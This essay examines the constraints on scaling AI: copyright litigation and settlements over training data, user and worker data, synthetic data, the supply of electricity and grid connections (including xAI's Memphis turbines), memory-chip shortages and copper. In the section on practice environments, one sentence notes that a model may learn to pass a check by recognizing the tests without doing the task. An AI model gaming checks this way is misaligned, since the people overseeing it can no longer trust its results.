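In June 2025, two judges of the same California court ruled within two days of each other on AI companies' use of books. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. He found that buying print books and scanning them was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with digital ones, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that training on protected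 works without permission would be illegal in most cases. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued had made the wrong arguments and offered no evidence for the right one.

The judges disagreed about competition from AI-written books. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which copyright law doesn't prevent even though it may also lead to an explosion of competing works. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because one person with a model can produce countless books in a fraction of the time. He thought a future plaintiff could win by proving that AI had flooded the market for, say, romance novels.

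Courts have also disagreed about whether a lost chance to sell training data counts as harm. Chhabria held that authors are not entitled to that market. But in February 2025, a Delaware court had ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a startup that used summaries of legal points from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database to build a rival search tool. That court held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). If other courts follow the Delaware ruling, every license a publisher signs will help publishers that sue, because it is evidence that such a market exists.

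On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision against ROSS. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described it as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in the pending cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks the ruling should worry generative AI companies (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few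 ways. ROSS copied a competitor's product to build a substitute for it, so its case is weaker than that of a company whose chatbot competes only loosely with any one book.

AI companies would probably keep training models even if they lost a series of fair use cases. Chhabria pointed out that a company that loses on fair use can often continue if it pays for a license, and he called the idea that adverse rulings would halt the technology "ridiculous". He predicted that if the companies need the works as badly as they say, they will find a way to pay for them.

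### What the piracy cost Anthropic

Anthropic's settlement with authors gives an idea of the price. After Alsup's ruling, the company still faced a trial over the pirated library, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Lawyers on both sides call this the largest copyright recovery in US history, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported that the settlement covers 482,460 works and that copyright owners had claimed 440,490 of them. The payment comes to about $3,100 for each listed book, before legal fees.

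Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), so the settlement equals about eight days' revenue. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that the company spent $9.7 billion in the first half of the year on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. At that rate, the settlement would cover four weeks of that spending.

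The settlement was much larger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the company agreed to it in September 2025. Kahn reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, up 1,300% on the year before, which implies about $1.2 billion for the first half of 2025, less than the settlement cost. Anthropic could afford it because investors expected the growth that followed, and because it could spread the payments over four instalments ending in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals. A startup without such investors might have gone bankrupt.

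A trial could have cost Anthropic far more. Statutory damages start at $750 a work for ordinary infringement and can reach $150,000, so damages for the 482,460 books could in theory have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion. The court that approved the settlement noted that such a large verdict might not have been upheld, because the Constitution limits very large awards. Still, the top of that range shows that copyright law could ruin an AI company if courts awarded the maximum damages.

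The settlement makes Anthropic pay for pirating books but does not restrict training. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but no models, and it says it never trained a commercially released model on the two main pirate libraries. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that the agreement covers only past copying, so authors can sue again over future conduct or over the models' output. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic can keep buying and scanning books. If a used book cost $20 to buy and scan (a made-up figure), all the books in the settlement would cost less than $10 million.

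### Conversations and recordings of work

People who use a chatbot also supply data. They ask questions that no website contains, correct mistakes and show which answers they find useful. They give up some privacy in exchange for a service that is often free. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats. If they agree, it keeps those chats for up to five years. Its contracts with business customers exclude their data from training. Large customers can insist on such terms, while individuals can only accept or decline the options offered, or use another service.

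European privacy law gives individuals more say over their data, but so far it has not kept companies from collecting data on a large scale. In May 2025 a consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused, partly because users could object and have Meta leave their posts out. A single objection barely affects the model, because millions of other users don't object.

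Recordings of people at work provide data that published text mostly lacks. The web holds plenty of finished spreadsheets but few records of someone building one, including the mistakes and corrections. So developers pay specialists to record their screens or write down each step of a task, and robotics companies pay people to wear cameras while they fold laundry or pack boxes. The workers earn a wage but make their own skills less scarce. Like publishers, they have little bargaining power individually. An accountant can't charge much for recordings when the developer has a thousand other accountants' recordings, even though all of them together might help a model do part of an accountant's job. Employees may also find it hard to refuse when their own employer records them.

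Some data is private, and its owners won't sell it cheaply. For example, a chipmaker's records of failed production runs may have no substitute, and the chipmaker won't want competitors to benefit from them. But it might give an AI system access to the records, under a contract that forbids wider use, because it wants the system to improve its factory. Competition can therefore lead companies to share data that they wouldn't license for any fee, though each model would learn only from the companies that gave it access.

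### Text from models and tasks with checkable answers

Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by a model for training, such as a clear explanation based on a messy web page or a thousand variations on a mathematics problem. The developer usually generates this data itself, which takes up some of its computing time. Some developers train on the answers of a rival's model, so the rival supplies the data unwillingly and loses part of its lead.

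A model trained on the output of other models can inherit their mistakes. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports that when each model in a series was trained on the output of the one before, the later models first stopped producing unusual cases and eventually produced nonsense. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that this didn't happen when synthetic data was added to the original human data instead of replacing it. Developers keep their human data, so collapse is more a risk of using synthetic data carelessly than a limit on the supply of data.

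Practice environments let a model learn from its own attempts. The environment sets a task and checks the result, for example by running a program's tests or comparing a number with the known answer. The model tries each task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model trained this way, with no worked solutions to imitate, went from about 16% to over 70% on a difficult mathematics competition. Specialist firms now build and sell such environments, often with programmers, lawyers or scientists writing the tasks and checks.

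The method works best where checking is quick. A computer can test a program in seconds, but nobody can quickly tell whether a business plan is wise or a novel is good, so developers still depend on human examples and human judges for that kind of work. A model may also learn to pass the check without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the tests.

Substitutes like these also use a lot of computing. Alsup noted that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, but would have had to spend more on writers, engineers and energy. If a model attempts each of a million problems 64 times in a practice environment, at 10,000 tokens an attempt, a data center has to generate 640 billion tokens. A developer that is short of text can therefore make up part of the shortage with more chips and electricity, which can't be copied the way text can.

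## How AI companies obtain electricity

The second premise, that companies can obtain the resources at scale, is harder to satisfy for electricity than for data, because each megawatt-hour has to come from a power plant over a line with spare capacity. AI companies have still kept increasing their supply, partly by building their own power plants.

### How much electricity data centers use

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over a period. Companies usually describe the size of a data center by its power, in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). A site that draws 1 gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours. That is about the amount that more than 800,000 American homes use in a year.

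According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is about as much as 55 one-gigawatt sites would use running all year. Consumption grew 17% from the year before across all data centers and 50% at those focused on AI.

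In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centers would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, slightly more than the 950 it had projected earlier in the year, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). This would be about 3% of the world's electricity. Evans's *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* (2026) explains that the projection assumes governments will carry out their firmly developed policies, but not every pledge. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) projects that data centers will use 7% of the world's electricity by 2035.

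AI accounts for most of this growth. Of the 120 gigawatts of new data center capacity that the IEA expects by 2030, more than three quarters is for servers designed for AI (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Data centers and AI*). The extra consumption of 515 terawatt-hours a year would average only 59 gigawatts, about half of the new capacity, partly because operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

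### Why the grid connection takes longest

A company can build a data center in two or three years, but a new high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long, O'Sullivan reports. Before a grid operator connects a large customer, it has to check that the nearby lines and transformers can carry the extra load at the busiest hour of the year, even if some equipment fails. If they can't, somebody has to find a route for a new line, get permission to build it and wait for transformers. Plentiful gas or sunlight elsewhere in the country doesn't shorten any of these steps.

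AI makes the problem worse by concentrating electricity demand. The IEA estimates that by 2027 a single rack of servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. In several major markets, the announced data centers would together need more power than the local electricity system supplies at its peak.

Delay also costs a company more than expensive electricity does. Suppose a company spends $40 billion to build and equip a 1-gigawatt data center and pays $60 per megawatt-hour for electricity (both figures are illustrative). Running the data center all year would use about $530 million of electricity, and doubling the price would add another $530 million. If the finished data center instead stood idle for a year while the company waited for a connection, the servers would lose about $4.3 billion in value, assuming they made up 65% of the cost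 and lasted six years, as Google's roughly do. The company would be better off paying double for electricity for eight years. It could avoid some of the loss by ordering the servers later, but it would still lose a year of sales.

Stock prices suggest that investors also see equipment, rather than energy in general, as the scarce input. The IEA studied the share prices of energy companies since the launch of ChatGPT and found that AI had not raised them across the sector, because AI's demand is too small compared with the whole energy sector. Some companies' value has become more closely tied to AI, including makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, some nuclear companies and some energy startups.

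### Ways around the queue

Generating electricity on site, usually from natural gas, looks like the quickest way around the queue for a grid connection. But a data center that relies on its own gas plant needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and maintenance. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses, so a 1-gigawatt site needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of gas power. An AI data center's power demand can also swing by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second. Gas plants struggle to follow such swings, so batteries are becoming critical, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

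Turbines have become scarce too. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is reliably faster than waiting for a grid connection when many companies build it at once. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is at most about a fifth of the new data center capacity it expects, and less if spare turbines are excluded.

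Many developers intend their gas plants to be temporary, but BloombergNEF warns that once a company has paid for a plant, it may be cheaper to keep running it after the grid connection arrives. If companies built and ran every gas plant they have announced for US data centers, the added emissions would equal 10% of the US power sector's 2025 emissions. Data centers on the grid also depend on fossil fuels. Natural gas is likely to supply around 60% of the electricity for US data centers in 2030, and coal nearly half of the electricity for AI data centers in China, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026).

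Reopening a closed nuclear plant gives a company steady power without the emissions from fossil fuels, and the site already has transmission lines built for a large power station. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years, and because of this deal the owner, Constellation, decided to restart it. The 835-megawatt reactor had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. The 1979 accident happened at the reactor next to it. Google made a similar deal in October 2025 for the 615-megawatt Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The two plants together would supply about 1.5 gigawatts, and the United States has few other closed reactors fit to restart.

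Microsoft's deal is a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy a plant's electricity for many years. The guaranteed income helps the plant's owner borrow money to build or repair the plant. Companies have signed many such contracts for wind and solar power, but the contracts don't shorten the queue for a grid connection or ensure that a data center runs on clean power at every hour. A company may buy enough solar energy to match its total electricity use over a year and still depend on gas plants at night.

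Data centers could also connect sooner if their operators agreed to use less electricity at the busiest times. For example, a local grid might be able to carry 10 gigawatts, while its existing customers use less than 9 except during 50 hours a year, when they use up to 9.5. The grid couldn't supply a new data center with 1 gigawatt at all times without an upgrade. But the utility could connect the data center immediately if its operator agreed to halve its use during those 50 hours. The data center would give up at most 25 gigawatt-hours, or 0.3% of its annual use. The operator could pause training a model or switch to batteries during those hours.

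*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025) estimated that existing US power plants could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up an average of 0.25% of their yearly use. The estimate doesn't account for whether local lines could carry the power. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for a grid connection, including solar farms, batteries and data centers. Flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

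Some companies would like to avoid the grid by putting data centers in orbit, where a satellite can stay in sunlight almost all the time. Google announced a research project on orbital data centers in November 2025, with two test satellites planned for early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. A 1-gigawatt orbital data center would need almost 3 square kilometers of solar panels, assuming the panels turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. It would also need large radiators, because space has no air or water to carry heat away. Technicians couldn't easily replace a broken server. Unless launches become much cheaper, a company that needs power quickly is more likely to buy gas turbines.

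### Colossus

xAI, now part of SpaceX, did exactly that in Memphis, Tennessee. In June 2024 it announced a data center called Colossus in a former appliance factory, and by September the site was running with 100,000 chips. A cluster that size needs about 150 megawatts. The local utility could supply only 8 at first and then 50, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers.

In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, said aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at xAI's site, together able to generate about 420 megawatts. xAI had no air permit for any of them and had applied for one covering only 15. The county health department said turbines didn't need a permit if they stayed for less than a year. Residents of nearby neighborhoods, most of them Black, complained that the turbines added to pollution from the factories and refinery already there. Tests that the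 city commissioned in June found no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants measured, but the law center objected that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. By then the site had a 150-megawatt grid connection. In July the health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 megawatts.

xAI used the same method on a larger scale for Colossus 2, a second data center in Memphis. It put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state regulator also let temporary turbines run without an air permit. In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines there, with a capacity of about 1,200 megawatts. Meanwhile the temporary ones kept running. "Dozens of temporary gas turbines" were powering the company's expansion in September 2026, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. That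 month Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 was the largest AI data center in operation, with 946 megawatts for its computing equipment.

The civil rights organization NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. It alleges that xAI unlawfully installed and ran dozens of turbines for Colossus 2, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*. The alleged emissions are more than 5,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

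The federal government sided with xAI. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's lawsuit as a plaintiff so that it could have the case dismissed, arguing that the NAACP couldn't sue over the government's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). The judge refused in October (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department could end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

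On October 30 the judge also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution rules, according to *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). She did not decide whether xAI had broken the law.

xAI therefore got the electricity years before a court could rule on how it had done so. Even if it eventually pays a penalty, it will have had the use of the data center in the meantime. Other companies may find this harder to copy. xAI needed regulators in two states who would treat the turbines as temporary, and judges elsewhere could follow the Mississippi ruling. A rival would also have to find enough turbines to rent.

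### When efficiency increases consumption

Companies can also get more computation from the electricity they already have by making their chips and software more efficient, though this may not reduce their total consumption. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because it became profitable to use them for more things. Economists call this the rebound effect. When efficiency makes a service cheaper, people use it more, which offsets part of the saving and can even raise total consumption.

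Suppose a data center runs 100 tasks a day and each uses 1 unit of energy. Its efficiency then doubles, so each task uses half a unit. If demand triples to 300 tasks, daily energy use rises from 100 units to 150. If demand grows only to 150 tasks, daily energy use falls to 75 units. It stays the same if demand doubles.

Data centers did about 550% more computing in 2018 than in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity, according to *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020). Electricity use rose so little because companies were moving work from their own underused server rooms to large, efficient data centers, a saving they could make only once.

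The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. Major AI companies reported three times as many active users over the past year. If each user had made as many requests as before, and of the same kind, a tenfold gain in efficiency would still have cut the energy used to serve them by 70%.

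People started using AI for more demanding work. Answering all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text replies would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of the electricity data centers use. Generating a video, reasoning through a problem or having an agent carry out a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple reply. Training new models also uses electricity.

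Some of this growth is not a rebound, because some people would have started using AI agents once they were good enough, even if each task had used as much energy as before. The IEA's figures can't separate these users from those attracted by lower costs. But while grid connections are scarce, a company has a strong reason to use any efficiency gain for more computing. If it has a 1-gigawatt connection and its new chips do twice as much work per unit of energy, it can sell twice as much computing from the same site. It is unlikely to leave half the connection unused while customers are waiting.

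### Whether the forecasts are inflated

Skeptics argue that much of the expected demand will never appear. A developer that wants one 500-megawatt site can apply to four utilities and withdraw the other three applications once one utility accepts, so the applications would total 2,000 megawatts. Other applicants have no customer or financing and hope to sell their place in the queue. Utilities may be slow to question the totals, because regulators usually let them earn a return on what they build.

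Many projects in the queues for grid connections may never be built. Rules in major markets require projects to reach a certain stage of planning, or developers to commit money, to keep their place, according to BloombergNEF. The IEA reports that satellite images show only about a fifth of US data center projects with on-site gas have started clearing land or building.

But the IEA's projection is much lower than the total developers have announced, and the agency says that bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA has used satellites to identify 93 large AI data centers under construction. Their planned capacity is around 50 gigawatts, about as much power as Great Britain uses at its peak. If these sites drew half of their capacity on average, they would use about 220 terawatt-hours a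 year, more than 40% of the growth the IEA expects by 2030.

The projection could still prove too high if there is a crash. The sites are designed for fifty gigawatts, but a developer that runs out of money can stop after the first building. The construction already under way is good evidence that the demand isn't just duplicate applications, but weaker evidence that AI companies will earn enough to fill the sites with servers.

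### Whether clean power would slow AI down

Even if funding continues, rising energy costs could make companies settle for smaller models. *Power Couple* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models mathematically when this would happen. In the model, a government first decides how much renewable capacity to provide for AI to maximize social welfare. A developer then chooses how capable to make its AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, to maximize profit. Reaching capability *x* takes energy proportional to *x*^(1+α), where α is zero or more. If α is 1, doubling capability takes four times the energy.

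How energy prices affect the capability a developer chooses depends on whether customers' willingness to pay rises as fast as the energy needed. Suppose an AI at half the maximum capability earns 3 and uses energy costing 2, for a profit of 1. At full capability, the energy costs 8. If the full-capability AI earns five times as much as the half-capability one, or 15, the profit is 7, and the developer will build it even if energy becomes considerably more expensive. Gui and Dai call this market-led scaling and think it may describe the most advanced AI today. In what they call resource-led scaling, the full-capability AI earns only three times as much, or 9. The profit is then 1 at either capability, so a small rise in energy prices makes the less capable AI more profitable.

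Extra renewable power leads to more AI in both cases, but it affects emissions differently. Under market-led scaling, the developer may use all the clean power available and still buy fossil power to run its AI at full capability. The resulting climate damage can give the developer even more reason to do this, because it makes AI more valuable for tasks such as forecasting storms. Gui and Dai call this the "adaptation trap". Under resource-led scaling, the same damage can lead the government to build enough renewable capacity to run AI entirely on clean power. When they used realistic figures for electricity markets, renewable costs and AI demand in the model, they found that either outcome was possible.

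AI can deepen the trap if it also makes renewable energy cheaper. Unless renewables become cheap enough to replace all the fossil power, the savings mainly make the most capable AI more profitable. However, the model deals with the cost of energy, and at present the wait for a grid connection is often a bigger problem for companies. A developer willing to pay for fossil power from the grid may not be able to get it for five years.

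In the model, competition between the two AI developers encourages investment in renewable energy only when the potential market for AI is moderate. In that case, competition lowers the developers' profit margins, so they pay more attention to energy costs and use more renewable power. When the market is large enough, margins stay high despite the competition, and both developers keep using fossil power to build the most capable AI they can.

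## Chips, factories and raw materials

A data center with a grid connection still needs chips, and some steps in making them depend on only one to three suppliers worldwide. These suppliers have expanded quickly since 2023, but less than AI companies would like, and the makers of memory chips have reasons not to hurry. Minerals are a smaller obstacle. AI uses too little of most metals to exhaust them, although China refines nearly all of a few that chipmakers can't easily do without.

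### From lithography machine to server

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon about 30 centimeters across. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, other machines etch the pattern and add material, and the factory repeats this for each layer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV lithography machines, and it sold fewer than 50 in 2024. One German firm, Zeiss, supplies the mirrors for these machines, so ASML can't expand much faster than Zeiss does. Chipmakers usually order the machines more than a year ahead.

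The machines go into fabrication plants, or fabs. The Taiwanese company TSMC owns about 90% of the world's most advanced fab capacity and makes the logic chips that do an AI system's calculations. A new fab takes at least two years to build and equip, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI.

A logic chip also needs data at high speed, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips. Only three companies make HBM in large amounts: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble the finished chips into servers. They can add assembly lines much faster than anyone can build a fab.

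Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes an AI chip's logic about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. So an order takes months to fill even when every factory has spare capacity, and years if it requires a new factory.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and memory became the scarcest part instead. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone makers for existing capacity, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid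 for packaging and HBM. Logic may become the next bottleneck, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a more advanced process that AI designers have so far used less.

### How fast computing capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or 2.5-fold growth a year. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Signs that growth has slowed further since 2024 aren't statistically significant, and they may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin chips by the end of July.

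If chip sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year, the total supply of computing power a year ago would have been 40% of today's, and chips less than a year old would provide the other 60%. A year without new chips would therefore be a severe interruption, even if every existing server kept running.

Computing power also grows faster than the physical industry behind it. Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts, compared with 400 for its predecessor, the A100, but Epoch AI counts one H100 as about three A100s. A company that replaced its A100s one for one with H100s would roughly triple its computing power with the same number of chips and 75% more electricity. Part of the 2.5-fold growth comes from such improvements in chip design, which don't require more fabs or copper.

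The supply of chips has grown substantially, so it gives no reason yet to reject the second premise. But steady 2.5-fold growth means adding more chips each year than the year before, and in 2026 memory makers could not add capacity fast enough to keep up.

### Why memory ran short

Each generation of AI chips carries more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its earlier H200. Memory's share of the four designers' spending on chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

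Micron told analysts that HBM also needs more than three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, and that the ratio is rising with each generation, S&P Global (2026) reported. Suppose a maker fills 100 wafers with ordinary memory, and each wafer yields one unit. If it switched 30 of those wafers to HBM, it would produce 70 units of ordinary memory and at most 10 of HBM. Its total output would fall by at least a fifth, even though it processed the same number of wafers.

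Memory makers switched to HBM and other server memory because hyperscalers buy in bulk, sign contracts years ahead and can pay almost any price. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that data centers will take 50–70% of all memory chips made in 2026. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the three makers have been shifting most of their wafer capacity to HBM and other server memory. SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier, has moved furthest toward HBM. Contract prices for ordinary memory rose about 90% in a single quarter, which has made phones and laptops more expensive.

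This shift has started to correct itself. Ordinary memory became so scarce that it earned Micron a higher profit margin than HBM did. AI companies have had to pay much more for 2027 deliveries of HBM, which has narrowed the gap in margins. Without that price increase, Micron would have had a reason to move wafers back to ordinary memory.

Memory makers don't expect new factories to end the shortage soon. Samsung expects it to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). SK Hynix warns that it could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). In June SK Hynix said it would spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) on three sites over the coming decades and bring its Yongin complex forward by 12 years. It said even this would not meet the demand it expects (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab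 timeline by 12 years*). The company may have only a sixth of its planned new capacity by 2028 (Saleem, 2026, *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity*). Micron's two new plants in Idaho won't open before 2027.

Memory makers benefit when customers believe a shortage will last, because worried customers sign long contracts. The market research firm Counterpoint Research is more optimistic and expects capacity for DRAM, the type of memory chip used in HBM, to grow 50% between 2026 and 2028. It has brought its forecast forward by more than six months.

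Even that growth looks slow compared with computing power that doubles every nine months. If data centers take 60% of all memory today and production expands by 50%, taking every memory chip in the world would give them 2.5 times as much as they get now. That is enough for one more year of growth at the recent rate, if each unit of computing needs as much memory as before. Memory makers will also fit more memory on each wafer, and AI developers are finding ways to use less of it. But AI companies can't keep growing this fast by taking memory from makers of phones and cars, because most memory already goes to data centers.

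### Why memory makers hold back

For decades, memory makers have built factories when prices were high, opened them at about the same time and then sold their chips at a loss. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, after the pandemic boom in electronics ended. The market research firm IDC thinks the makers have learned from this. *Why the memory market is still tight* (IDC, 2026) calls supply "more controlled than constrained" and describes makers who let prices rise instead of rushing to produce as many chips as they can.

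When there are only three sellers, each can earn more if all of them limit output. Suppose each sells 100 units at a price of 10 and a cost of 3 per unit, for a profit of 700. If one maker adds 20 units and the price slips to 9.2, it earns 744 while its rivals drop to 620 each. If all three add 20 units and the price falls to 7.6, each earns 552. A maker that expects its rivals to match any expansion therefore does better by not expanding, even without an agreement between them. Hyperscalers face the same kind of problem when they decide how much to spend on AI, but they have not collectively held back. Memory makers have been more successful at this, perhaps because they went through a glut recently. A lawsuit accuses DRAM makers of going further and fixing prices, and Saleem thinks SK Hynix's slow expansion could help the plaintiffs.

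SK Hynix has the money to build faster. According to Ganglani, it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the minimum of 40 trillion won it plans to spend on capacity in the whole year. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, although much of this comes from one-off gains on its stake in another memory maker, Kioxia. These figures don't prove that the company is holding back on purpose, because fabs also need permits, large power connections and workers with rare skills, and more money doesn't always shorten the wait. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that increasingly complex manufacturing is also slowing new capacity.

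Shareholders have also encouraged caution. In March 2026 Micron said it would spend more than $25 billion on production that fiscal year, when analysts had expected $22.4 billion, and the news overshadowed an upbeat sales forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that by July investors worried that record spending on data centers would end in another glut. By late October SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their peak value, despite the company's record profits.

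AI companies can pay suppliers to expand less cautiously. Micron has signed 26 long-term "take-or-pay" agreements, which oblige customers to pay even if they no longer want the chips, according to 鲍's report on its September earnings call, *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*. The agreements are worth about $150 billion, some run until 2031, and customers have backed them with $32 billion, most of it in cash deposits. Micron now plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its new fiscal year, roughly what it had planned for all of the previous one, and more in the second half. Most of the increase will pay for new fabs. SK Hynix has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity in advance, and Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. Epoch AI cites reports that customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

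These contracts move much of the risk of a glut from the chipmakers to their customers. Matsuoka calculates that the data centers now planned will pay off only if AI use, measured in tokens, roughly doubles every year for four years and prices for the best models stay high. If use grows more slowly, the customers will still owe money for memory they don't need. Micron is still somewhat cautious, though, and intends to return all of its excess cash to shareholders over time, starting in December 2026.

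### Copper and the cost of poorer ore

According to *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025), one of the largest data center sites can contain almost as much copper as a midsize mine produces in a year. But data centers' total copper use could be only about 2% of world demand by 2030, or more than half a million tonnes a year. At an illustrative price of $15,000 a tonne, half a million tonnes would cost $7.5 billion, about 1% of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, so they could easily outbid other buyers for it.

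Copper could become a problem if the whole economy grew several times larger. Miners dig up the richest deposits first, and the copper content of the ore they mine has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. A tonne of copper now requires at least 200 tonnes of ore, up from at least 50 in 1900. In Chile, the copper content of ore fell by about a quarter between 2003 and 2013, and copper mines' energy use rose 46%, partly because they produced more.

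Copper from poorer ore costs more mainly because mines have to dig and crush more rock. Mines turn the ore into a concentrate that is about 30% copper, whatever the ore's grade, so smelting costs hardly change. As a rough rule, halving the grade doubles the equipment a mine needs for each tonne of copper.

People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and nearly all of it is still in use in buildings, cables and machines. If doubling the size of the economy requires doubling the copper in use, miners have to produce another 800 million tonnes. The table extends this calculation to larger economies, using surveys of the amount of copper in deposits of each grade.

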